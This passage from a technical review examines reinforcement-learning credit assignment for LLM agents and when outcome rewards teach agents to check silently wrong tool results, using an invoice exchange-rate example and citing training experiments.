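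The network may learn to ignore the original cause. If the last page shows an overcharge, the network can predict failure from that page alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They reduce it by feeding the network the differences between successive states, so that later inputs do not repeat the effects of earlier ones.

In one test of RUDDER, a bomb explodes at the end of the episode. Each move towards it brings a small penalty and each move away a small reward, but an agent that reaches the bomb has a 50% chance of a large reward at the end. Checking work similarly requires an agent to accept a small immediate loss for an uncertain later benefit. RUDDER learned faster than the older methods at every delay tested. Across 52 Atari games, it learned faster than the standard method on 32 and more slowly on 20.

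None of these tests involved language-model agents. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) also applies RUDDER, but its version takes eight numbers per step as input, such as whether an object has been repaired, while a language-model agent's history contains thousands of words. Because redistribution depends on a learned prediction, it places the 0.9 penalty for a silent tool fault on step 27, where the error shows. It does credit a check with +0.098 at the right step if the network has seen enough checks.

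### Step-level grouping

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, keep GRPO's comparison of whole attempts and add a comparison of single steps. Their method, GiGPO, looks for identical states that occur in several attempts, or several times in one, and compares the actions the agent took there. Each action's return is the final reward discounted by the number of steps still to come. The combined advantage is

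$$A(a_t)=A^{\text{attempt}}+\omega A^{\text{step}},$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step comparison. A state that occurs only once contributes nothing, and if no state recurs, the method reduces to GRPO.

The main tests are ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO scored 90.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, GiGPO scored 72.8% and GRPO scored 66.1%. More than 65% of ALFWorld states recurred. An agent working with free-form notes and live web pages would probably see far fewer exact repeats.

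Whether grouping handles a tool's error correctly depends on what counts as the same state. If the state includes the tool's answer, attempts that received the wrong rate, 4.98, form their own group. Grouping then compares attempts that checked the rate with attempts that accepted it, which is fair because all of them received the same error. But according to *TAPO* (2026), GiGPO groups steps by the current observation from the environment. A blank invoice form looks the same whether the agent's notes contain 4.98 or 4.70, so GiGPO would compare the two attempts at that step and penalise a correct multiplication by 4.98.

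Discounting may also discourage checks. Suppose eight attempts all receive the right rate, but one checks it and finishes a step later than the others, so its discounted return is slightly lower. After division by the standard deviation, the check receives −2.65 however small the difference, because when seven of eight values are equal, the eighth is always $\sqrt7$ standard deviations from the mean. Real attempts differ in length for many reasons, which would dilute this effect. Feng and colleagues also tested GiGPO without the division, which avoids the effect, and it worked about as well.

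Comparisons between single steps are more specific than comparisons between whole attempts, but noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the balance between the two at each step according to how improbable the agent's response was, which might help with rare actions such as checks.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Hindsight methods start from a successful outcome and ask how much more likely it makes a given action. By Bayes' rule,

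$$\rho(h_t,a_t)=\frac{P(a_t\mid h_t,\text{success})}{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid h_t,a_t)}{P(\text{success}\mid h_t)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the action helped. When the tool is wrong in 10% of runs, a check has a ratio of $1/0.902\approx1.11$. When the tool is always wrong, only checked runs succeed, and the ratio is $1/0.02=50$.

The ratio is difficult to estimate. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the language model the successful final state and measure the probability it then assigns to each earlier action. They compare this with the average over the run and add the result to the GRPO advantage. The extra calculation takes about 8% of training time.

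The HCAPO method has two weaknesses with silent faults. In a failed attempt, the ratio multiplies a reward of zero, so it can't single out the step that went wrong. In a successful attempt, a check that merely confirmed the rate may look unnecessary. HCAPO agents learned to leave out apparently redundant actions, which shortened WebShop runs from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. Leaving out such actions is an improvement in a shop with reliable pages, but learning to do so could discourage checking elsewhere. However, HCAPO sets negative hindsight scores to zero in successful attempts, so a confirming check would miss a bonus but not incur a penalty.

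*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra model calculation. It merges identical states from all the attempts into a graph, estimates the chance of success from each state, and credits each step with the change in the logarithm of that chance. The table shows success rates from the paper's comparison of 7-billion-parameter agents.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.4% | 75.4% |
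| GiGPO | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 96.9% | 82.4% |

The gains on ALFWorld are large, but those on WebShop depend on the baseline. The HCAPO figures match those of Tan and colleagues, who compared them with a GRPO result of 66.1%. HCAPO has no advantage on WebShop over the 75.4% baseline in this table. Neither benchmark deliberately includes wrong tool results, and the agents in this comparison remember only their two most recent steps, so the results provide little evidence about old values in an agent's notes.

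The derivation behind GraphHCA also assumes that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A tool that is sometimes wrong breaks this assumption. The lookup at step 3 would lose credit when the tool returned 4.98 and gain it when the tool returned 4.70, though the agent did the same thing both times.

A trainer can also use hindsight to correct for luck directly. Mesnard and colleagues let the baseline use facts that emerge later, as long as the agent's action did not influence them. A trainer who plants faults knows which attempts were corrupted and could compare each with the usual result under that corruption. If unchecked corrupted attempts nearly always fail, another such failure is no worse than expected, so its advantage before any division is close to 0 instead of −0.875. For natural faults, the trainer would first have to discover that the rate was wrong.

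In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replace some of a run's actions while keeping its chance outcomes as unchanged as possible, then divide the resulting change in reward among the actions. In a small test task, the agent's first action leads either to a stage where its last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Of the methods they tried, only theirs gave the first action more credit for choosing the stage where the last action mattered. They tested it on small artificial problems, not on language-model agents.

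### Branching from intermediate states

A trainer can also restart attempts partway through and compare what follows. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) runs some attempts from the beginning, then adds branches after tool calls that make the model's next words less predictable. Steps shared by several branches receive the average of those branches' advantages, and later steps receive the advantage of their own branch. Across 13 benchmarks, the method did better than training on whole attempts and used half as many tool calls.

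If all eight attempts branch off after the tool has returned 4.98, they all start from the same bad result. If only one of them checks, the steps up to the lookup receive $(2.65-7\times0.38)/8\approx0$, which is almost no credit or blame, while the branch with the check receives +2.65. But branching doesn't make the agent more likely to check. If it checks with probability 0.02, 85% of such groups still contain no check.

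Branching where the model's uncertainty rises may also miss silent faults. Dong and colleagues found that uncertainty rose less after results from a code tool, which are often plain numbers, than after search results. A wrong but plausible exchange rate may therefore not trigger a branch.

A branch that begins before the lookup calls the tool again, and the fault may not recur. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) measures how such randomness affects credit when several agents fight a simulated fire. An agent's credit is the reward with its action minus the reward without it. The credit was never negative when the fire followed the same random draws in both versions, but with separate draws it was negative in 47% of 65,536 samples, so useful actions often appeared harmful. Repeating the same draws requires control of the environment, which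 a trainer has in a simulator but not with a live currency service.

### Process rewards

A process reward gives each step its own score. Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes one method that restarts the agent from intermediate steps and counts successes. It also describes AgentPRM, which scores actions by their promise and their progress towards the goal. Other methods derive step scores from final results or from preferences between whole runs. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent cites the turns it considers critical, and training gives those turns more weight after comparing successful and failed attempts. An agent that never doubted the exchange rate would have little reason to cite the turn in which it looked up the rate.

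Whether a process reward encourages an agent to check for tool errors depends on what the reward measures. A judge that scores steps only on the evidence the agent had, as TRAVERSE does, gives the agent no reason to check, even if the judge is accurate. Scores from restarted runs penalise the sensible lookup at step 3, but they give a check full credit. If 4.98 is in the history and only 2% of restarted runs succeed, a check that rescues the run raises the chance of success by 0.98, which is ten times the credit that the learned value estimate gave it.

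A trainer can also reward specific precautions. Wang, Su and colleagues give their tutoring agent credit for steps such as reading the source material before writing and looking at a student's history before recording new work. An unauthorised change to the student's records reduces the whole reward to zero. Training raised the agent's success rate on 60 test tasks from 51.5% to 80.7%. This comparison is with the untrained model, so ordinary outcome rewards alone might have produced some of the gain. The step scores also go into one final reward, which GRPO spreads evenly over the attempt.

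A similar rule could require a second source before the agent approves an invoice. The agent would earn credit for the check whether or not the tool was wrong in that run, so the reward would no longer depend on luck. But the trainer would have to know in advance which results need checking.

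## When an outcome reward is enough to make checking pay

A trainer who rewards only finished tasks doesn't need to know in advance which results need checking. If checks raise the agent's average reward, training can reinforce them. Whether they raise it depends on how often the tools are wrong, how well a check works, and how much time or compute it takes.

### The value of a check

A check is an extra action that an agent takes to get information. Suppose the invoice agent is about to multiply by the exchange rate and can first look up the rate in a second source.

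| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that the tool's result is wrong | 0.02 or 0.10 |
| $q$ | Chance that the check catches and repairs a wrong result | 0.8 |
| $L$ | Loss that a repair avoids | 1 |
| $c$ | Cost of the check | 0.01 |
| $f$ | Chance of a false alarm about a right result | 0.05 |
| $F$ | Cost of a false alarm | 0.2 |

A successful run earns 1 and a failed run earns 0, so $L=1$ is the whole reward. An average loss of 0.2 per false alarm means that one false alarm in five ruins a run that would have succeeded. Checking could reduce the reward through a penalty on long runs.

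When the result is wrong, the check saves $qL$ on average. When the result is right, the check loses $fF$ on average. The agent pays $c$ in both cases, so checking pays if

$$p\,q\,L > c+(1-p)\,f\,F.$$

| | 2% of results wrong | 10% of results wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | 0.0160 | 0.0800 |
| Expected cost of false alarms | 0.0098 | 0.0090 |
| Net benefit before the check's cost | 0.0062 | 0.0710 |
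| Net benefit after the check's cost | −0.0038 | 0.0610 |

Checking therefore lowers the average reward at a fault rate of 2% and raises it at 10%. The break-even rate is

$$p^{*}=\frac{c+fF}{qL+fF}=\frac{0.02}{0.81}\approx 2.5\%.$$

Without false alarms, it would be 1.25%, so in this example false alarms matter about as much as the effort of checking. They may matter less in practice, since agents in the experiment with forced reflection wrongly distrusted 3.2% of correct results, but this never made an answer wrong.

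Factories face the same choice with incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none rule", under which the cheapest plan, given certain assumptions, is to inspect either every part or none. The condition above also leads to checking every result or none if the agent can't tell the results apart, because they then all have the same $p$. An agent can check selectively only if something distinguishes the risky results, such as a tool's record of past mistakes. One of Deming's assumptions is that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves. The invoice agent has no such test, so a wrong rate can reach the client.

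### Information has to change a decision

Ronald Howard set out the general theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In one example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its competitors' lowest bid. If it knew that figure, it could bid just below it, or stay out if the price would not cover its costs. The value of the information is the expected profit from the best bid with the information, minus the expected profit from the best bid without it. In general, if $U$ is the benefit of a decision $d$ and $o$ is what the decision maker learns,

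$$\text{value}=\mathbb{E}_o\big[\max_d \mathbb{E}(U\mid d,o)\big]-\max_d \mathbb{E}(U\mid d).$$

This value is never negative, because an ideal decision maker can ignore what it learns. Under the checking condition, even a check that takes no effort can do harm, because the agent may react badly to false alarms. At a fault rate of 2%, about three quarters of the alarms in the example are false, assuming the agent repairs every error it catches. An agent that changes the rate at every alarm will therefore often replace a correct figure.

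The formula also implies that information is worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove a version of this that is easy to get wrong in software. A program that scores a check by how much it reduces the risk of the planned action, on average, will never make one that uses any resources, because that reduction is always zero. Suppose the rate has a 10% chance of being wrong and the agent will use it regardless. After a perfect check, the risk is 100% in a tenth of cases and zero in the rest, so the average is still 10%. The open-weight models that kept reporting counts after a warning from Dip and colleagues' software were in a similar position, since the warning seldom changed what they did.

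Two checks can also be worth more together than separately. If a second source gives 4.70, one of the agent's two figures is wrong, but the agent may not be able to tell which. A third source can show which. Wang and colleagues therefore let their program look two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile.

They also work out how the best choice depends on the stakes. In their example, an agent might reasonably use a stored shipping address unchecked for routine documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable. In their model, the agent can act, check or decline to act. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check gives the right verdict 90% of the time, and the penalties are 0.01 for checking and 0.2 for declining. A confirming verdict lowers the chance of a wrong address to 1.2%, and a contrary one raises it to 50%. With these made-up numbers, the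 agent should act without checking if the penalty for a mistake is below about 0.5 and check if it is between 0.5 and 15.4. Above 15.4, it should decline without checking, because the 1.2% risk left after a confirming verdict is too serious to justify checking and then shipping.

An outcome reward of 1 or 0 removes these distinctions. The agent loses the same reward whether its mistake overcharges the client by 28 ringgit or 28,000, so training gives it no reason to check more carefully when more money is involved. Declining gets 0, the same as failing, so a check that can only lead the agent to stop and ask the consultant cannot raise its reward, however useful the question would be to the consultant. Unless the trainer gives some credit for a justified refusal, a check can raise the agent's reward only if it leads to a repair.

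### When to check

The agent could check the exchange rate on arrival, at first use or later. Agents collect many results they never use, and checking those is wasted effort. At a fault rate of 10%, checking a result that the agent will certainly use has a benefit of 0.071, or 0.061 after subtracting 0.01 for the check. If the agent uses only one result in ten, checking every result on arrival has an average net benefit of $0.1\times0.071-0.01=-0.0029$ per result received. Checking only at first use raises this to $0.1\times0.061=0.0061$.

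In the invoice run, checking just before the multiplication at step 19 is still early enough to prevent any damage. But waiting is a mistake if the evidence disappears. A web page may show only today's rate, or the software may have deleted the tool's original output from the agent's history. If the agent uses half of its results, checking each result on arrival is better if waiting would lower the chance of repair by more than 10 percentage points, for example from 0.8 to 0.65.

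After first use, a repair involves rework. At step 20 the agent has to redo one multiplication, and a few steps later it may also have to correct a draft invoice. The expected penalty for rework is small when faults are rare. If each repeated step carries a penalty of 0.01 and a repair requires four of them, rework adds only $0.1\times0.8\times0.04=0.0032$ to the average penalty for a check. The approval at step 24 matters much more, because afterwards $q$ is zero for the original goal of a correct invoice.

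The best time to check may therefore be just before the action that cannot be undone. A comparison with the purchase order at step 23 would require a little rework but would test the rate, the multiplication and the hours billed together. Operators of large computers use similar timing for saved states. In one scheme in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), the computer checks for errors before it saves the last checkpoint in each cycle. If it finds one, it returns to the last verified point and repeats the work, so it never has to go back further than the end of the previous cycle.

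Wang and colleagues' program runs checks immediately before an action that changes something, and checks only the facts that action depends on. In tests on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool use, it spent 33.9% less on checks than a static policy with the same information. Neither approved any harmful actions at the checking stage.

Timing also mattered more than frequency for the coding agents in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026). They solved 76.6% of their problems when verification ran only in the closing phase (4% of steps) and 75.0% when it ran every five steps (21% of steps). The difference is small, and the evidence is indirect because this verifier compares possible next actions instead of testing tool results.

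### Reinforcement learning when observations cost something

Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied a more general form of this problem. At each step, an agent can observe its current state, but doing so reduces its reward. If it doesn't observe, it has to rely on the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020), Bellinger, Coles and colleagues train agents on a "costed return", which is the total reward minus the penalties for observing. As training goes on, the agents measure less and rely more on their own estimates of the state. According to *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021), agents trained in this way learn to measure only when the goal requires it.

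Kapoor and Nair (2025), in *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost*, prove when it is best to look at every step. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions.) Let $V^*(s')$ be the lowest expected future cost from state $s'$ when observation is free, and $Q^*(s',a_2)$ the same cost if the agent must begin with action $a_2$. Looking every time is optimal if the price $k$ of an observation satisfies

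$$k<\alpha\min_{s,a_1,a_2}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_1)\big[Q^*(s',a_2)-V^*(s')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the discount factor. The sum is the expected cost of committing to $a_2$ without seeing where $a_1$ has led. If some single action would be best in every state the agent might have reached, the sum is zero and the theorem gives no reason to look. This is Howard's principle again.

In Kapoor and Nair's example with two states and two actions, the threshold is 0.05. If the penalty for looking is 0.01, the agent should always look. At 0.25, the theorem no longer applies. They then calculate the best policy for an agent that may take at most $N$ steps in a row without looking, and prove that this limit lowers the return by at most $\alpha^N k/(1-\alpha)$. Computing the exact best policy without such a limit is generally impractical, because there are infinitely many possible sequences of unobserved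 actions.

A common shortcut is to choose each action as if all later uncertainty will disappear, then decide whether to measure. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, prove a bound on how much reward this can lose. The loss can be considerable, as in a simulated taxi task with a high penalty for observing, where the shortcut scored −19.7 and Kapoor and Nair's method scored −9.8.

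Other results concern learning in an unfamiliar environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs*, Nam, Fleming and Brunskill prove a limit on the number of episodes in which their algorithm performs clearly worse than the optimum. This limit grows polynomially with the size of the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, Ryabchenko and Mou (2025) consider agents whose actions reveal the state only with some probability. They give an algorithm whose total loss during learning grows at the rate already known for agents that see everything. That loss is measured against the best policy under the same limits on observation, and the proof assumes that the environment has a simple linear structure.

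These theorems are encouraging, but they leave out two difficulties of silent corruption. First, in most of these models, observations are always correct, and an agent that hasn't looked knows that it hasn't. The invoice agent has already looked, and it has no sign that the 4.98 it saw is wrong. Second, the algorithm for which Nam and colleagues prove a guarantee observes at every step while it explores, so it cannot miss the benefit of observing. A language-model agent that seldom checks has to discover that benefit by chance.

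### Five conditions for outcome reward

An agent can learn to check from outcome reward alone only if five conditions hold. The table shows what happens in the example when one of them fails. Unless stated otherwise, 10% of results are wrong.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Faults occur in training | With no faults, a check loses 0.020 on average |
| The grader knows the true answer | If the grader relies on the wrong value, a check loses 0.099 |
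| An independent check exists | With no chance of repair, a check loses 0.019 |
| The agent sometimes checks | The benefit of 0.061 never appears in the training data |
| Length penalties are small enough | Above a cost of 0.071, a check doesn't pay |

The fault rate in training affects how much the agent learns to check. Training with perfect tools discourages checks, because they only take time and cause false alarms. Training with many faults may produce an agent that checks too much when it moves to better tools. If an agent learned to check at a fault rate of 10% and the real rate is 1%, each check lowers its expected reward by about 0.012.

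A check is independent if it doesn't share the tool's fault. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) compare a test that uses few resources but depends on the same tool as the work it is testing with independent checks that use more. The dependent test may be best while the tool is probably healthy. As the agent's estimate of the chance of a fault rises, that test becomes less useful and the agent should switch to an independent check, or to no check at all if the resources for an independent check outweigh the benefit of preventing errors. These results come from a mathematical model and simulations of it, not from measurements of real agents.

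Their analysis also shows that the simple condition can fail because it treats each check separately, even though repairing an error also stops it from spreading to later steps. In their model of a chain, each step may introduce an error or inherit one from the step before. If each step introduces an error 2% of the time and nobody checks, about 45% of results are wrong after 30 steps. If a check at each step catches 80% of inherited errors, the share settles at about 2.5%. A calculation that counts only the benefit at the next step will therefore undervalue an early check.

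### A grader with the same wrong value

Suppose the trainer's grader, like Kaynar and colleagues' monitor, calculates the expected total from the agent's tool outputs. If the tool returned 4.98, the expected total is 49,800 ringgit.

| Agent's behaviour | Invoice | True grader | Grader that uses 4.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the tool's rate | 49,800 | 0 | 1 |
| Checks and corrects the rate | 47,000 | 1 | 0 |

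In a group of eight attempts where only one checks, GRPO now penalises that attempt as strongly as it would reward it with a true grader. With more training, the agent accepts wrong rates more often and scores higher on this grader.

An outcome reward can still teach an agent to check when the grader shares some of the tool's faults. If the grader makes the same mistake as the tool on a fraction $m$ of the wrong results, a repair gains the reward in $1-m$ of cases and loses it in $m$. The expected benefit of repairs becomes $pqL(1-2m)$. With 10% of results wrong, checking is still worthwhile in the example as long as $m$ is below about 38%. A trainer who plants the faults avoids the problem by saving the correct value before altering the tool's answer.

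### Length penalties

Trainers often penalise long answers to save computing time. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common formula that gives a correct answer of $l$ tokens (pieces of text) a reward of $1-\gamma l$ and a wrong answer 0. With $\gamma=0.00005$, a 200-token check lowers the reward for a correct answer by 0.01.

Applying this penalty only to correct answers can keep checking worthwhile even for a weak agent. Suppose an agent completes just one task in ten even when the tools work. Correcting an exchange rate seldom makes its run succeed, because something else usually goes wrong, so the benefit of checking falls from 0.071 to about 0.007. A penalty of 0.01 on every run with a check would outweigh that benefit. If the penalty applies only to successful runs, it averages about 0.001 per run, and checking is still worthwhile.

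Penalties that don't adjust for difficulty can suppress useful work. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a uniform penalty on each reasoning step severely reduced a small model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a gentler penalty that applies only near the maximum length and is weaker for correct answers to problems that most attempts fail. This would favour checks when all eight attempts receive the same wrong rate, because nearly all of them then fail. It would help less when only one attempt in eight is corrupted, because the task then looks easy.

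When all eight attempts succeed, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify a small length penalty, just as it magnifies the small loss of reward from an extra step under discounting. The checking condition compares average rewards, so it is reliable only if training preserves their relative sizes, as it does when it subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

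### Incentive and discovery

Even when a check pays, the agent may not learn to make it. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the agent checks, and $\Delta$ the net benefit of a check. If a single parameter $z$ controls the choice through the usual logistic formula, $\pi=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the average reward changes with $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta.$$

The incentive is $\Delta$, and the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ reflects how often training can compare the two choices. With $\Delta=0.061$, the rate is 0.0012 for an agent that checks 2% of the time and 0.0128 for one that checks 30% of the time. For an agent that never checks, the rate is zero regardless of the incentive. At low checking rates, most GRPO groups contain no check at all. A larger reward for success does not change that, but a prompt or some training examples that make the agent check occasionally might.

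An agent may also be able to weigh whether checking is worthwhile but lack the information it needs. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can open a box to check it, which shrinks the prize, or commit to a box. The model Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it was not told how likely each box was to hold the prize, and in 94% when it was.

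Their experiment with factual questions shows that checking can improve accuracy but lower the average reward. An agent that looked up every answer was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for one that never did. But each lookup reduced the reward by between 35% and 90%, so the agent that looked up every answer earned an average reward of 0.213, compared with 0.226 for the other.

Ding and colleagues also used GRPO to train an agent to read data files whose format it didn't know. The agent could test one aspect of the format at a time or run its code to see whether it worked, and each test or run reduced the final reward. Training raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but the agent always tested something before running any code, even when a run reduced the reward only slightly. The untrained model already did this, so the agent did not need to discover testing during training.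 When the agent also received estimates of the likely format from a small separate model, it learned to vary its behaviour with the size of the reductions, and its average reward rose to 0.268.

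## What training experiments show about learning to check

Ding and colleagues' agent already tested file formats before training, so their experiment could not show whether an outcome reward creates a habit of checking. Other training experiments come closer to answering that question, though most had different aims. Their relevance to the invoice agent depends on what the trainers rewarded, whether the faults were silent, whether the agents checked more after training, and whether they did so for faults they had not met in training.

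### Training with faulty tools

*PALADIN* (2025) trains agents on examples of tool calls that visibly fail and how to recover from them. The recovery rate was 23.75% for the untrained model and 89.86% for the trained agent. Examples of recovery seem essential, because an agent trained only on successful runs did well when tools worked but could not recover when they failed. PALADIN also retrieves recovery examples while the agent works, so training may account for only part of the gain.

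The agent learns by imitation, which avoids the problem of a late reward. But it learns how to respond to error messages, and a wrong exchange rate of 4.98 doesn't produce one.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, include wrong content as well as visible errors. Their method, COVERT, starts from simple tasks with a known correct tool call and answer. It then makes them harder, for instance by rewording the request, adding useless tools or altering what the tool returns. The training uses GRPO, and the reward depends on the alteration:

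- With noisy output, the right value sits somewhere in a long system log. A program compares the agent's call and answer with the originals, so the agent earns the reward by finding the value.
- With erroneous output, the tool returns an error message or incorrect content. A small language model, which knows what kind of alteration the task contains, judges whether the agent noticed the problem and responded suitably, for example by reporting it.

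For wrong values, then, the agent is rewarded for noticing the fault rather than for completing the task despite it. The simulated tools allow little else, because the correct tool always returns its prepared output and any other call returns a generic error. If the prepared output were a wrong rate of 4.98, a repeated lookup would return 4.98 again and a second source would return an error. The agent could earn the reward by expressing doubt, but it could not find the true rate.

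COVERT raised a 14-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy on two tests of tool calling, from 56.5% to 59.9% on BFCL v3 and from 53.0% to 59.3% on ACEBench. The tools in these tests did not appear in training, so the gains carried over to new tools. In the ACEBench category that Xu and colleagues say covers noisy and erroneous outputs, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 36.5% to 50.7%, but the larger model's rose only from 68.6% to 70.4%.

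The training did not improve performance on longer tasks. The larger model's score fell from 15.6% to 14.9% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and from 14.0% to 13.0% on ACEBench's agent tasks. Xu and colleagues expected this because their training tasks are short. They did not measure how often the agents checked a result.

Sakib's back-office agents did train with some silent faults, but the success rates combine these with the more common visible errors.

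### Checking that nobody rewarded

Some evidence comes from experiments in which the tools worked normally and the trainers rewarded only results. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares seven versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. One had only learned from examples. Five then went through GRPO training, each in a different field, and the last trained on a mixture of all five fields. In one test, each version saw only its final answer and judged whether that answer was right. In the other, it saw only its reasoning and judged whether that reasoning was good enough to support a right answer. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks.

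| Reinforcement learning | Judging final answers | Judging reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Following instructions | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Office tasks with tools | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Mixture of all five | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Every kind of training improved models' ability to judge final answers, but only training with tools improved their ability to judge reasoning. The model trained with tools was rewarded solely for the state of a simulated workplace at the end of the task. *To Mix or To Merge* proposes that an agent learns to monitor its own work because it has to evaluate each tool result during the task. This is the most encouraging result for outcome rewards, although nobody tested the explanation.

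False alarms partly explain the low score after mixed training. On IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, the model scored 27.5 for judging its reasoning. It completes about 93.5% of these tasks correctly, so on roughly two thirds of all tasks it must have rejected reasoning that led to a correct response. The model was instructed to reject if in doubt, and any unreadable verdict was scored as a rejection. But the average on the other three benchmarks also fell, from 87.0 to 68.3.

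Each model judged its own work, so differently trained models judged different material. They also judged only when asked, whereas the invoice agent has to decide for itself to look up a rate again.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, measured what agents do without being asked. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent separately on eight collections of tasks, with the same training method and a pass-or-fail reward each time. They examined two runs in detail, one on short programming puzzles with automatic tests and the other on freelance-style jobs.

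| Change per run after training | Programming puzzles | Freelance jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | +31% | −8% |
| Turns | +32% | −11% |
| Reasoning tokens | +116% | −42% |
| Self-correction phrases | +81% | −59% |

The puzzle-trained agent solved 18 of 100 software repairs that it had failed before training, and failed one that it had previously solved. Raoof and colleagues suggest that the puzzles encouraged effort because the agent passed about half of them throughout training, so working harder could still improve its chance of passing. Late in training the effort became excessive, and the average reward fell from a peak of 0.51 to 0.14. About 80% of the final attempts ran out of time.

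The two agents are probably harder to compare than the table suggests. Before training, the puzzle agent used 0.63 self-correction phrases per run and the freelance agent 19.7. Both started from the same model, so they were almost certainly measured on different test tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

Self-correction is also only loosely related to checking. Before training, the freelance agent often got stuck repeating malformed tool calls, so making fewer self-corrections after training was an improvement. A language model that compared 30 pairs of runs preferred the trained agent in 22. The counts show that a pass-or-fail reward can make an agent do more or less work on a task, depending on what it trains on. But neither agent faced planted faults, so the counts don't show whether the extra tool calls would have exposed a wrong value.

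### Taking a second look at a picture

A model that answers questions about pictures can check its first impression by enlarging part of the image. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, trained two such models with a zoom tool and rewarded only the final answer. They tested 21 versions of each model, from the start of training to the end, with and without the tool. The difference in accuracy, $G$, can be written as

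$$G=\Pr(\text{wrong without the tool, right with it})-\Pr(\text{right without the tool, wrong with it}).$$

The first term is the gain from using the tool and the second is the harm. If the tool corrects 10% of answers and spoils 8%, $G$ is 2 percentage points. Training that reduces the spoiled answers to 3% raises $G$ to 7 points, even though the tool corrects no more answers than before.

The harm from using the tool fell steadily in both models. The gain rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, which had not used the tool before, but declined in Qwen3-VL, which had used it before. Part of the decline is a good sign, because the models were learning to answer more questions without the tool. Ma and colleagues therefore also followed the questions that each model had failed at the start. The tool corrected more of these as training went on, but its success rate hardly improved on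 those the model still could not answer without it.

They then looked at 370 questions that the trained Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong both with and without the tool. It had not zoomed in on 271 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 of these and judged that it should have zoomed in on 82. If the sample is typical, the model failed to zoom in when it should have in about 60% of the 370 failures. It did zoom in on the other 99 questions, but it chose the wrong region in 52 and gave a wrong answer despite seeing the right region in 37.

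Even after 1,600 training updates with an outcome reward, the model often did not enlarge the picture when doing so might have helped. The comparison with the invoice agent is imperfect because an enlarged picture is always accurate. These models had to add to a poor first view of the picture, whereas the invoice agent has to allow for its tool being wrong.

### Learning the wrong reason to use a tool

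Outcome reward can also teach an agent to use a tool at the wrong time. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for code. In one training run, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that looked like a reference to a web index. The researchers then added the same tag to mathematics problems.

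On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training, the agent made search calls at a rate of 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Two other search-related cues raised the rate by 9.5 and 20.1 percentage points. A needless search often does not harm the answer, so the outcome reward does little to correct the habit.

The shortcut appeared only under certain conditions. Programming-related cues attached to the mathematics problems caused little needless use of code on factual questions. The agent had improved at the factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it formed shortcuts only for a tool it had learned to use well. The cue also had to be strongly associated with the tool. With one cue, the shortcut was clear when at least 80% of the cued training questions called for a search, and almost absent at 70%.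 Each result comes from a single training run, so these boundaries are approximate.

Planted faults could create the same problem. If a trainer corrupts only currency lookups, or always corrupts the first tool call, an agent can earn the reward by checking only those calls. It would then look careful in tests that resemble its training but accept a wrong tax rate.

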